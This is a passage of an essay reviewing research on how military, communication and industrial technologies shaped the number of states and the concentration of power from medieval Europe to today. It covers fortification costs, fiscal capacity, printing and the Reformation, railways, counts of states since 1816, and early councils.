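Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, argue that the cost of fortification pushed cities into larger states. A fortified border protects the towns behind it, so the cost per town falls as a state grows. In a three-by-three block of cities, eight of the nine lie on the edge and need walls, but in a ten-by-ten block only 36 of the hundred do. Independent cities could in principle share the cost through a league, but each had reason to let the others pay, whereas a central government could compel everyone to contribute. The Hanseatic League won territory from Denmark and then gave it up because no member wanted to bear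 the cost of holding it. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its rival The Hague from building walls, and when the Spanish approached, Delft suggested burning The Hague down because it had no walls.

To test this, Mangini and Petroff digitized a map of 6,378 fortified cities between central France and the Polish-Russian border, with the type of wall and a rough date for each. They added 422 cannon makers and the borders from Abramson's data. They measured location by dividing a city's distance from the nearest border by its distance from the middle of its state, so a low figure means a frontier town.

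| Comparison | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Walls built after 1450 and before | −1.03 (log) | Border ratio 64% lower |
| Artillery-proof and simple walls, both after 1450 | −0.35 (log) | Border ratio 29% lower |
| Bastions and the cheaper bulwarks, both after 1450 | −0.39 (log) | Border ratio 33% lower |
| Areas with and without a cannon maker | +0.215 | 22 points more likely to have an artillery-proof wall |

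After 1450, builders put new walls nearer to borders, and the most expensive ones nearest of all. This supports the idea that states spread the cost of defense over a wide territory. It is weaker evidence that cannon created those states, because a kingdom that had grown through marriage would also fortify its frontier.

A further test with limestone, the main building material, has the same limitation. Before 1450, cities far from limestone were slightly less likely to build stone walls, but the link was tiny. Doubling the distance lowered a city's chance of having a stone wall by only about 0.3 percentage points. After 1450 the link disappeared, as expected if states were paying for the transport. (The paper's text describes this change as negative, but its table shows it as positive, which fits the argument.)

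The most direct test of whether the number of polities fell divides the map into half-degree squares and adds up the length of border that disappeared in each. The average square lost 49 kilometers of border between 1190 and 1450 and 87 kilometers between 1450 and 1790. That is 77 percent more, but the later period is longer, so the rate per century rose by about 35 percent. Squares that eventually got an artillery-proof wall lost no more border than the others until 1600, but clearly more after that.

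This delay is hard for the theory to explain, since cannon had been breaking walls for a century and a half by then, and the new fortifications were 75 years old. Mangini and Petroff reply that cities give up their independence only under threat, and that the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) was the first war to threaten nearly all of them. But the war could also have produced the pattern by itself. Armies fought over the places most worth fortifying, and Abramson's data exclude a state while a foreign army occupies it. A border that vanished in 1632 and came back in 1648 still adds to the total, because the measure counts only disappearances. However, the effect outlasted the war, which occupation alone can't easily explain.

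The map also doesn't show whether a wall was built before or after the borders around it moved, because it dates all the later walls only to 1450–1800. In some cases the conquest clearly came first. France, for example, took Gravelines from Spain in the 1650s and then rebuilt the town's defenses as part of a royal plan for the new frontier.

Mangini and Petroff think their theory is compatible with Abramson's finding that small states survived so long, because a city rich enough to build its own walls did not need a king. Their map omits most of Italy, which had many of the richest cities, so they could not test this explanation in the region where it matters most. Cannon may well have determined which borders moved, but most of Europe's small states still existed in 1790.

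### The growing weight of money

In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) argue that war strengthens states only when winning depends on money. They start from a puzzle about Tilly's account, which is that constant war in medieval Europe, and in China between 475 and 221 BC, did not produce the kind of centralized tax state that Europe had by 1800.

An invented formula shows the logic. Let r be one ruler's share of two rivals' combined revenue, and let m, between 0 and 1, be the importance of money in war. That ruler's chance of winning is

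p = ½ + m(r − ½)

If m, the weight of money in deciding wars, is 0.1, a ruler with 80 percent of the revenue wins 53 percent of the time. If m is 0.9, he wins 77 percent of the time. When money hardly matters, war discourages state building, because building a tax system means a hard fight with the nobles and mostly increases the revenue an enemy could capture. When money matters a lot, a ruler of a united country has strong reason to build one. A ruler whose nobles and provinces resist faces a harder political fight and will probably lose the revenue to a conqueror anyway, so he gives up. In the full model, as war becomes even more expensive, all the competing states end up building tax systems.

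European revenues did diverge in this way. The major powers together collected 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 and 4,400 tons around 1780. England's revenue grew 78-fold, while Venice's only doubled. Poland had half of England's revenue in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780. Gennaioli and Voth also compiled data on 374 battles and found that revenue increasingly predicted the winner over the course of the seventeenth century. After that century, countries with fewer predecessor states and fewer languages collected more tax, as the model predicts.

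Battles are an imperfect test. The new fortresses made them less decisive, and Gennaioli and Voth quote the soldier Roger Boyle, who estimated in the 1670s that there were twenty sieges for every battle. Weak armies tend to avoid battle, so the data omit many of the most lopsided contests. Revenue also partly reflects earlier victories, since conquered provinces pay taxes.

In this account, divided states lost, whatever their size. Poland was one of the largest countries in Europe, and its neighbors finished partitioning it in 1795, eight years before most of the tiny church states of the Holy Roman Empire disappeared. That helps explain why Abramson found that larger states ended more often than small ones. Expensive war concentrated power partly by destroying big states that could not tax their own people.

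Few people other than kings could afford a regiment of musketeers, although a single musket cost much less than a knight's horse and armor and its user needed far less practice. A reply under Fitzsimmons's post on Broadstreet predicts that cannon would centralize power because of their cost, while firearms would, at least in theory, disperse it. But musketeers were most effective in ranks, firing and reloading together, which took constant drill. Gennaioli and Voth count this training among the reasons states began to keep standing armies, and after 1650 governments increasingly supplied the weapons from their own arsenals.

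Geography may have mattered more than either weapon. In simulations by Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and Lin, either terrain or the location of productive farmland is enough on its own to make China unite repeatedly while Europe stays divided. China invented gunpowder, but it had been a single state many times before anyone there had a gun. Comparing neighboring districts within Europe is therefore a better way to study the effect of cannon than comparing Europe with China.

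### Presses, Protestants and princes

Johannes Gutenberg introduced the printing press in Mainz around 1450, and the power it most plausibly broke up was the Church's. In 1415 a church council had the Czech reformer Jan Hus burned at the stake, and his movement stayed mostly within Bohemia and Moravia. A century later, printers spread Martin Luther's criticisms across Europe within months, and several princes protected him. Printing may explain part of the difference, but Hus and Luther also differed in language, allies and luck.

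Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) tested the connection between printing and the Reformation city by city. Cities with presses tended to be rich and literate, and such cities might have turned Protestant without printing. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press for reasons unrelated to their religious leanings. He estimated that having at least one press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The method assumes that closeness to Mainz mattered only through printing, which is debatable because Mainz lay in the part of Europe where the emperor was weakest and local rulers could most easily defy both him and the pope.

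In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold looked instead at competition among printers. They used printers' deaths, which opened local markets to newcomers at more or less random times, and found that cities with more competition were more likely to pass Reformation laws. A city's only printer could depend on the council or the bishop, but where there were several, a reformer could usually find one willing to print their work.

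Western Christendom therefore went from one religious center to several, and within each Protestant territory the prince often gained what Rome lost. Davide Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman studied how resources moved in *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018). Secular rulers took over the wealth of closed monasteries. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took administrative jobs, and students turned from theology to subjects that prepared them for government. New construction shifted from churches toward palaces and offices. The three economists attribute these shifts to a change in bargaining power, since a ruler who could choose between two churches no longer had to concede as much for the support of either.

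Grzymala-Busse's argument that popes kept central Europe divided gives another reason to expect princes to gain, since a pope whom half of Germany ignored was less able to keep rulers weak. But the princes were the main beneficiaries, not the emperor. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, which made the small German states harder to overrule from above. So within a century, printing probably helped to disperse religious authority across Europe, concentrate authority inside many territories, and keep Germany divided.

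### Railways and the telegraph

Railways seem well suited to central government because they are expensive, need one coordinated network, and carry officials and soldiers. *Railroads and Reform* (2022), by Alexandra Cermeño, Kerstin Enflo and Johannes Lindvall, finds that they helped the Swedish state extend its control over schools in the nineteenth century. It compares localities that national school inspectors could reach by train with those they could not. In the localities they could reach, a larger share of children attended permanent public schools, and more of them studied history and geography, which taught them that they belonged to a nation. Local and religious authorities kept more control in remoter places. The evidence is stronger for attendance than for the curriculum.

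Across Europe as a whole, the arrival of railways in an ethnic minority's region increased separatist mobilization and secession on average. *The Train Wrecks of Modernization* (2025), by Yannick Pengl, Carl Müller-Crepon and colleagues, found this by combining data on the rail network's growth between 1816 and 1945 with maps of where ethnic groups lived. The result appeared in difference-in-differences comparisons and in models that tried to remove the influence of governments' choices about where to build.

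Research on railways and separatism found two opposing effects. A line from the capital into a minority region extends the state's reach and makes rebellion harder, while lines between towns within the region let its people trade, read the same newspapers and organize. Separatism grew most where the country's dominant ethnic group was small, the state was weak, the economy was poor, and the minority region was large. France could use its railways to make its provinces more French, but the Habsburg Empire had no majority ethnic group and was much less able to use railways to unify its population.

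Fewer studies cover the telegraph, and most concern trade. Tianyi Wang's *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* uses the growth of the American network between 1840 and 1852 to measure the effects of faster news from Washington. In places that got the news sooner, newspapers printed more about national politics and more people voted in presidential elections. Some of the extra coverage was about slavery, however, and eleven states tried to secede within a decade of 1852.

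The best-known case involving an empire is India in 1857. When soldiers rebelled near Delhi, telegraph operators sent a warning north, and British commanders in the Punjab disarmed Indian regiments before those regiments could join the rebellion. This is a small example of Taagepera's argument about messages. But it is only one episode, and nobody knows what the garrisons would have done if the news had come by horse.

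### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell argued in his essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that power tends to gather in a few hands when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical weapons" and rifles and hand grenades "inherently democratic" ones. His rule extends to other tools if we also consider whether they can be bought in small amounts. A half-built fortress gives no protection, so a small power must pay for all of it or go without, whereas a village can buy iron spears one at a time.

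The rule that expensive weapons concentrate power and cheap ones disperse it fits bronze, the early Iron Age and the siege cannon. It does not fit the later Iron Age, when Assyria and Persia built their empires with cheap iron. It also does not fit Japan, where Portuguese traders brought handguns in 1543 and local smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Within fifty years, Toyotomi Hideyoshi ruled a country that had been divided among warring lords. In 1588 he ordered his officials to confiscate the peasants' weapons, including guns. Steppe herders, whose horses cost them little, fit the rule for most of history because they lived in scattered, quarrelsome groups, but under Genghis Khan and his heirs they built the largest land empire ever.

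In each of these cases an effective army was expensive even though the weapon was cheap. The outcome seems to depend on the price of the whole force, including training, food, pay and command, and on whether a ruler can keep the weapon from everybody else. Hideyoshi could disarm villages. Kamehameha, who united Hawaii, faced rivals who also had Western guns, but he had better access to foreign ships and advisers. This version of the rule is more accurate but much less useful for prediction, because when a technology is new, usually nobody can foresee how the forces using it will be organized.

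Expensive technologies did not always concentrate power. Railways were among the most expensive and indivisible technologies of the nineteenth century, yet in much of Europe they helped separatists. Orwell expected the atom bomb, the most expensive weapon yet, to leave the world divided among two or three super-states. Two superpowers did dominate the next four decades, but neither annexed the rest of the world, and the European empires broke up into dozens of new states that had no bomb.

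## Yearly data on states since 1816

Political scientists have listed the states that existed in every year since 1816, so we can follow the raw count through steam, electricity and computing. The lists all show the number of states roughly tripling since 1945, but they differ widely for the nineteenth century. One shows the number doubling before the First World War, and another shows it falling by three quarters.

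### Four counts for 1820

The best-known list comes from the Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded in 1963 to study the causes of war. Its *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) counts a country as a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. After 1920, a country had to either belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or have more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers. By these rules there were 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, and China did not join the list until 1860.

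*Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) dropped the British and French test and counted any self-governing polity with at least 100,000 people whose sovereignty others accepted or did not contest. It found 134 states in 1816 and a low point in 1912. The second version of the dataset, described in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020), lowered the threshold to 10,000 people and raised the total for the whole period from 363 states to 482. Their later book, *Before Colonization*, puts the number in 1820 at about 219, according to a review in Asian Review of Books.

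*The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation* (Papanikos, 2026) uses another list, with 36 states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. Papanikos attributes the increase to rising incomes, literacy and human rights. On the longer lists, the number of states fell for a century before it rose, so there is no steady increase to explain.

| List | 1820 | Eve of the First World War | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
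| Correlates of War | 23 | about 45 | about 195 |
| Papanikos | 36 | – | 195 |
| ISD, version 1 | 125 | 54 | over 190 |
| ISD, version 2 | about 219 | about 56 | about 195 |

Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2022) use the version 1 figures in *Globalization and Political Structure*. The prewar figure for version 2 is an estimate based on the list of 120 added states in Butcher and Griffiths (2020), *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*. Of those 120, only Jabal Shammar in Arabia and Aussa in the Horn of Africa were still independent in 1914. Lowering the population threshold therefore added nearly a hundred states at the start of the century and almost none at the end, which increased the measured decline in the number of states from 57 percent to about 74 percent.

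Starting in 1816 also makes the fall look larger in some places. In South Asia, the number of states rose sharply during the eighteenth century as the Mughal Empire lost control of its provinces. A list that began in 1700 would include this rise as well as the later fall, when the British absorbed those states.

### What colonial conquest removed

Of the 120 additions, 17 were small German and Italian states that disappeared when those countries united, and most of the rest were in Africa and Asia. Nearly half of the 120 ended between 1880 and 1914, when European powers divided Africa and completed their conquests in Southeast Asia. Griffiths (2025) says this may be the largest extinction of states in history, and that most statistical research on the period has included only about a tenth of the states that existed. Some states fell to non-European powers, such as the kingdoms of Gera, Gomma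 and Gumma, which Ethiopia conquered as it expanded with imported rifles.

Some of these states were very small or only loosely independent. Eight of the 120 were on Bali, and one of them, Gianyar, lost its independence three times between 1842 and 1900. Many nineteenth-century states outside Europe had no fixed borders. A ruler's authority weakened with distance from the capital and could overlap with a neighbor's, so a village might pay tribute to two courts. Some rulers on the list would not count as centers of power under a strict definition, because a stronger king could overrule them.

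In *Before Colonization* (2025), the political scientists Butcher and Griffiths found that war and trade led these states to decentralize about as often as to centralize. The sultans of Aceh, on Sumatra, could not monopolize the pepper trade, and dozens of local rulers grew rich enough from it to govern themselves. Butcher and Griffiths think the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas limited how centralized a state could become. This agrees with Taagepera's argument about messages, and it suggests why outsiders with steamships and telegraphs could govern areas that local kings could not.

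Even the longest list leaves out most of Africa's independent communities. *Africa as a Success Story* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2026) reports an estimate of about 45,000 polities on the continent in 1880. At most 2 percent, or 900, resembled states, and these held 44 percent of the population. More than half of Africans therefore lived in some 44,000 smaller polities that no dataset of states includes.

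If those communities count, this is the strongest evidence for the escalation claim in any of the records. The world had more than 45,000 polities in 1880. If nearly all of them lost their independence by 1914, leaving only the 56 or so states on the lists, the number halved more than nine times in 34 years, far faster than at any time in Taagepera's series or the European maps. The technology of the time plausibly contributed, since Europeans relied on steamboats, machine guns, and quinine for malaria.

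But states often annexed territory on a map long before they really controlled it. Colonial governments had few officials and commonly ruled through local chiefs, so many villages kept settling most of their own affairs. The annexed polities were also so small that their loss hardly affects any count weighted by size.

### More states, but different ones

*Membership Has Its Privileges* (Fazal and Griffiths 2014) counts 64 states in 1945 and nearly 200 in 2014. Most of the increase came from the breakup of the overseas empires and later of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Demand for independence rose even faster than the number of states. The paper identifies 403 movements since 1816 that declared independence, had a flag and at least 100 members, claimed at least 100 square kilometers, and lasted at least a week. On average, fewer than nine were active each year before 1945, compared with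 51 afterward.

A few conquered states, such as Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, became independent again, but most did not. E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics* explains that other governments recognized only the top-level units of each overseas empire, however arbitrary their borders. Buganda had been an independent kingdom in the nineteenth century, but Britain refused it separate independence in 1960, and it became part of Uganda in 1962. Africa went from about 45,000 polities to a few dozen colonies and then to 54 states. Decolonization therefore reversed very little of the decline if villages count as polities, but much more of it if only states count.

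### The price of being small

The number of states rose while electricity, aviation and computing spread around the world. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore present the best-known theory of why the number might rise, which is based on a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of its government over more taxpayers, but its people also want more varied things from that government, so more of them have to live with policies they dislike.

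In simplified form, the cost per person of belonging to a country with s million people is

cost = F/s + hs

where F stands for everything that becomes cheaper per person in a larger country and h for how quickly disagreement grows with size. The cost is lowest when s = √(F/h). If F is 400 and h is 1, the best size is 20 million, and a world of 200 million people would have ten countries.

Trade affects the best country size by changing F. When borders block trade, a small country's firms have few customers, so a large home market is worth a lot. When trade is open, those firms can sell abroad. If open trade lowers F from 400 to 100, the best size falls to 10 million, and the same world would have twenty countries. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000), in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, tested two implications and found that a country's size helps its economy less when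 it is more open to trade, and that the world's trade regime has influenced when new states form.

Alesina and Spolaore also expected democracy to encourage secession, since a ruler who ignores voters can hold together regions whose people would rather leave. They concluded that people free to choose would create too many countries. People in a border region who secede gain a government closer to their wishes, but they ignore the higher taxes that everyone else must then pay.

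The theory explains the twentieth century better than the nineteenth. In Gancia and colleagues' data, trade grew from about 2 percent of world output in 1820 to 8 percent a century later, while the number of states fell by more than half. Trade then dropped to about 5 percent between the world wars. Under the theory, the number of states should have fallen too, but about 16 new ones appeared. The timing after 1945 also fits poorly. Maddison estimates that exports were still only 5.5 percent of world output in 1950, less than in 1913, and by then India, Pakistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia were already independent.

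Gancia and colleagues try to explain both the fall and the rise in the number of states. Borders obstruct trade, so they do more economic harm as railways and steamships lower transport costs. At first the best remedy is to remove borders by creating larger countries or conquering colonies. As countries grow, however, more people live under policies that do not suit them. Eventually two levels of government work better, with small countries providing schools and welfare and an international union setting the rules for trade. Running a union as a separate level of government is expensive, so unions come late.

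In data since 1870, growing trade was associated with territorial expansion before a country joined such unions and with contraction afterward. An earlier column by Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2018) reports that war decided more than a third of territorial disputes before 1950, while diplomacy decided nearly 90 percent after that. Both patterns fit the model, but the unions appeared at about the same time as the United Nations, the Cold War and nuclear weapons, any of which could have made borders safer.

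Bonfatti and Coşar (2022), in *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era*, emphasize the spread of industry instead. In their model, joining an empire gives a farming region cheaper access to the manufactures of one industrial country. The gain to the region, as a proportion of its income, is

g = ((τ^(σ−1) + n − 1)/n)^(β/(σ−1)) − 1

Here n is the number of industrial countries, τ is the markup that differences in law and language add to imports, σ measures how easily buyers switch between countries' goods, and β is the share of income spent on manufactures. Suppose τ is 1.5, σ is 3 and β is 0.5. With one industrial country, joining its empire raises a region's real income by 22 percent. With five, the gain is 6 percent, and with twenty it is 1.5 percent, because nineteen of the twenty suppliers are outside the empire. If administering a region costs 4 percent of its income, the gain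 exceeds the cost with one or five industrial countries but not with twenty.

If this is right, the same technology first concentrated power and then dispersed it, depending on how many countries had it. The model leaves out the wishes of colonized people, and it treats conquest as a way to lower trade costs, which describes many colonies too favorably. But neither problem affects its central mechanism, which is that an industrial country gains less from controlling a market once the people there can buy from many other industrial countries.

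### Conquest, nationalism and nuclear weapons

Fazal and Griffiths give more weight to security. Conquest used to eliminate states often, but since 1945 Fazal and Griffiths count only two states destroyed by force, South Vietnam and Kuwait (which regained its independence within months), and 140 new states. The United Nations Charter prohibits taking territory by force, and a new member can also get loans from the International Monetary Fund. In 1909 Tomáš Masaryk, later the first president of Czechoslovakia, wanted the Czechs to stay in a federal Austria because he thought they could not survive alone beside Germany. Someone in his position today would have less reason to think so, although Russia's annexations in Ukraine since 2014 show that the prohibition can fail.

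Nationalism alone only partly explains why the number of states grew after 1945. The number of independence movements rose from six in 1910 to 37 in 1918, after President Woodrow Wilson endorsed self-determination. More than half of the movements of 1918 soon died out, mostly because governments suppressed them. Lithuania won its independence, but the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. Demands for independence were strong again after 1945, but more of the new states survived. The norm against conquest mainly protects existing states, so it does not explain why Britain and France, exhausted by war and facing resistance in their colonies, gave up so many territories.

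Griffiths (2014), in *Secession and the invisible hand of the international system*, adds nuclear deterrence and the end of rivalry among many great powers. A country with nuclear weapons does not need distant provinces as a buffer against invasion, so it can lose them and still be secure. That may have made Moscow more willing to release the Soviet republics in 1991. However, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal, which held on to its African colonies until 1974, all lost their empires without ever having nuclear weapons.

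All of these explanations try to explain a single reversal, and most of the proposed causes arrived within a few years of each other, so yearly data cannot separate them well. I would not put numbers on my best reading, but security seems necessary, since open trade is of little use to a small state that its neighbor can annex. Cheap transport and the spread of industry then made independence more practical. On that account, technology in the twentieth century did more to increase the number of states than to reduce it.

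### Weighing states by strength

These lists take no account of strength. Fazal and Griffiths note that states born after 1945 started with about a tenth of the material capability of those born earlier. Their measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which Singer's project created. It is the average of a state's shares of six world totals:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military spending + military personnel) / 6

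A state with a tenth of the world's people, a tenth of its steel and so on would score 0.10. The United States scored about 0.38 in 1945. That share alone means the effective number of states by capability was at most 6.9, although the raw count was 64. In 2007 China scored 0.199, the United States 0.142, India 0.073, Japan 0.043 and Russia 0.039. Those five shares mean the effective number was at most about 14.6.

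In 1972, Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used the index to measure concentration among the major powers alone. Their measure runs from 0, when all the powers are equal, to 1, when one power has everything. It was about 0.24 in 1820, 0.21 in 1913 and 0.42 in 1946. The table converts these values into effective numbers and adds a value for 2007.

| Year | Major powers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
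| 1820 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 1913 | 8 | 6.1 |
| 1946 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 2007 | 7 | 3.7 |

Capability became less concentrated among the major powers during the century of steam and railways, as the United States, Japan and a united Italy joined them. The big increase in concentration followed the Second World War, which destroyed or exhausted most of the competitors. A smaller increase followed the First World War, when the measure rose to 0.37 before falling back. Defeat in war explains these increases better than the arrival of any technology does.

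The index has obvious faults. It covers only an empire's home territory, so it leaves out the people of British India. It also gives steel as much weight as military spending, and includes neither nuclear weapons nor computing. China leads in 2007 largely because of its population, steel and soldiers, although the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces.

Shares of world output are simpler. Maddison's estimates, which adjust for differences in prices between countries, give these percentages:

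| Year | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 32.9 |
| 1870 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| 1913 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 8.8 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| 2001 | 3.2 | 21.4 | 12.3 |

Britain never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output. Adding India raises its share in 1913 to about 16 percent. Maddison has no world total for 1945, but world output was almost certainly smaller that year than in 1950. The American economy was about 13 percent larger in 1945 than in 1950, so its share must have been at least 31 percent. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, China has about a fifth of world output and the United States about 15 percent. At market exchange rates, the United States is still ahead, with about 26 percent to China's 17.

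The world's largest economy produced a third of world output in 1820, before industry had spread beyond a few countries, and produces about a fifth now. The leading industrial country, however, was much larger in the age of electricity than in the age of steam.

Total output can overstate a country's power, though. China produced nearly twice as much as Britain in 1870, but Britain had already defeated it in two wars. Most of China's output went to feeding its own people, which left little for a navy. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore multiplies total output by output per person. By this measure, Britain in 1870 was about three times as powerful as China. Today's China also looks weaker relative to the United States by this measure than by total output.

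### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that a country gains lasting economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. The inventor's head start matters less because the largest gains come late. Engineers had a practical industrial dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity did not noticeably raise overall productivity for about another five decades. Many scholars of international politics instead think that a country rises by dominating new industries such as cotton textiles, steel or chemicals, which earn it monopoly profits until other countries learn to copy them.

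In Ding's theory, the scarce resource is ordinary engineers, who are needed in large numbers. A factory owner who buys a new machine needs people to install it, repair it and adapt it to local work. Engineering schools and technical associations train these people and spread what one industry learns to others. A country with the best laboratories can therefore still fall behind one that has a larger number of competent engineers.

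He tests this against the older theory in three periods.

| Period | Outcome | What the older theory emphasizes | What Ding emphasizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain rises | Profits from cotton textiles | Iron machinery across many industries, and skilled mechanics |
| 1870–1914 | United States overtakes Britain | New industries such as chemicals, where Germany excelled | Manufacture with interchangeable parts, and many mechanical engineers |
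| 1960–2000 | Japan fails to overtake the United States | Production of computers and electronics | Use of computers across the economy, and training in computer science |

Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes. Its new industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, and it dominated production of several key electronic goods. Yet Japan did not become the leading economy, as it should have if success in new industries were enough. The United States used computers in many more sectors, and the gap in computerization widened in the 1990s, when Japan stopped catching up. Japan's stock and property markets also crashed at the start of that decade, so slow adoption of computers is not the only possible reason for its stagnation.

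Ding's thesis also considers military threats and differences between national forms of capitalism, and finds that diffusion explains the three cases better. But three cases are few, and productivity is only one source of power. The theory also addresses which state leads rather than how many centers of power there are. Slow diffusion gives rivals time to catch up, but it can also favor one very large country with good technical schools. The United States overtook Britain this way and was the world's strongest state by 1945.

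### How much of its lead Britain kept

Britain's lead lasted several generations and then mostly disappeared. In Maddison's data, British output per person was 42 percent above the Western European average in 1820 and 63 percent above it in 1870. The gap had fallen back to 42 percent by 1913 and to 5 percent by 1973. Since the average includes Britain, Britain's lead over its neighbors was somewhat larger at each date. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 percent in 1880 and fell to 14 percent by 1913, when the American share was 32 percent.

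Britain also depended on other countries for much of its gain. Hanson's *Britain Was Too Small* cites a simulation by the economists Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor. British income per person rose by 45 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s. In the simulation, it would have risen almost as much without the Americas, because Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia could have supplied substitutes for American cotton, sugar and grain. But if a victorious France had cut Britain off from Europe, Africa and Asia, income would have risen by only 5 percent.

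Hanson concludes that Britain was too small to support the industrial revolution alone. The three economists also stress military power, which gave Britain easy access to foreign markets. Britain needed customers and suppliers more than it needed to keep its machines secret. Its navy could keep trade routes open without stopping Belgium, Germany or the United States from building their own factories.

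## Records of who shares power inside states

Lists of states and shares of world output treat each state as a single unit, whoever governs it. When the Roman Republic became an empire, aristocrats loyal to the emperor replaced elected officeholders, but a count of states would show no change. To learn how power was divided inside states, we need records of who sat on councils, who could refuse a ruler, and who could vote.

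### Councils before elections

*The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Stasavage 2020) calls a government an early democracy if the ruler had to govern jointly with a council or assembly whose members did not depend on the ruler's favor. The Huron of North America had village councils and a central council. Hernán Cortés thought the government of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, was almost like that of Venice. The Azande of central Africa had an autocracy. Their king appointed provincial governors, usually his sons, and nearly all the cleared paths through the forest led to his court, so governors often had to pass through the court to reach each other.

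Stasavage used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 societies that anthropologists coded from ethnographies, to measure how common councils were. Six percent of the societies had no government above the household, 38 percent had government only in the local community, and the rest had some central government. Councils helped to govern slightly more than half of the local communities, but they took part in only a third of the central governments. About two thirds of the local councils were open to much of the community.

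Ethnographers described most of these societies in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, so Europeans could have introduced some of the councils. That seems less likely because Stasavage found that societies with more foreign words in their languages were no more likely to have councils. If the sample is representative, many of the small polities that colonial powers conquered had shared power more widely than the colonial governments that replaced them.

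Councils were also rarer in densely populated places. Among 172 Native American groups in western North America, more than three quarters of those with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile had a council. The proportion fell at each higher level of density, and no group above 25 people per square mile had a council. Stasavage's explanation, which resembles Carneiro's theory of states, is that rulers have to consult people who can easily leave but not those with nowhere to go.

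### What a ruler needs to know

Stasavage thinks rulers also shared power because they did not know how much their subjects produced. To see why this matters, suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 40 in a bad one, with equal chances, and needs 30 to survive. A ruler who could see the harvest would take 70 sacks in good years and 10 in bad ones, an average of 40. A ruler who could not see it could safely demand 10 every year. Demanding 70 every year would bring in 70 in good years and cause a revolt in bad ones. If the ruler loses 20 sacks in a revolt, the average is 25.

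Now suppose a council offers to report the harvest honestly if the ruler never takes more than 50 sacks. The ruler then averages 30 sacks a year and gains by sharing power. But if surveyors can measure the harvest for 5 sacks a year, the ruler averages 35 without the council and no longer needs it. If the surveyors cost 15 sacks, the ruler would average only 25 without the council, and so keeps it.

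The villagers would gain by reporting a bad harvest every year, but Stasavage argues that they also want a ruler who can afford to protect them, which gives them some reason to be honest.

*Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) tested this idea with data on how much the potential harvest varies between neighboring pieces of land. Councils were more common where it varies a lot, which makes it harder for an outsider to guess what a village can pay. The relationship disappeared in societies with bureaucrats, as we would expect if officials can supply the same information. The land's average productivity mattered less. Councils existed in 66 percent of the societies on better land and 55 percent of those on worse land.

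These are correlations, although governments can hardly have caused the natural variation in the land. Variable harvests could also encourage trade or food sharing, which a council might manage, but Stasavage still found the relationship after accounting for both.

In his account, several technologies made it easier to govern without consent. Writing let officials communicate over long distances and keep records for years. By the end of the fourteenth century, Chinese officials had maps of soil quality for individual plots and used them to set tax rates. Aztec officials recorded soil types with glyphs. In England, the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's register of taxable wealth, hardly mentions soil, and European governments began to map it only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Intensive farming also made harvests easier to assess. Yields per hectare in China, ancient Egypt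 and Sumer were three to four times those of medieval England.

Stasavage concludes that Europe's technological backwardness gave democracy a chance. European kings needed assemblies to raise taxes, and by the time they could build large bureaucracies, the assemblies were used to acting together and could help control the officials. On this view, the same technology can have opposite effects depending on whether the assembly or the bureaucracy came first. This reading is plausible, but it rests on a few large regions that also differed in many other ways, so it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of hundreds of societies.

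A study of armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra provides better causal evidence that visible output attracts rulers. Heldring (2025) describes it in *Historical Government*, a review of research on early and modern states. When the world price of coltan, a bulky ore that is hard to hide, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled in the mining villages, taxed the ore and offered protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose later, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. The villages did not cause the price changes, so the prices very likely caused the armed groups to move. The study does not show whether taxing visible output also weakens councils.

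### Officials who answer to rules

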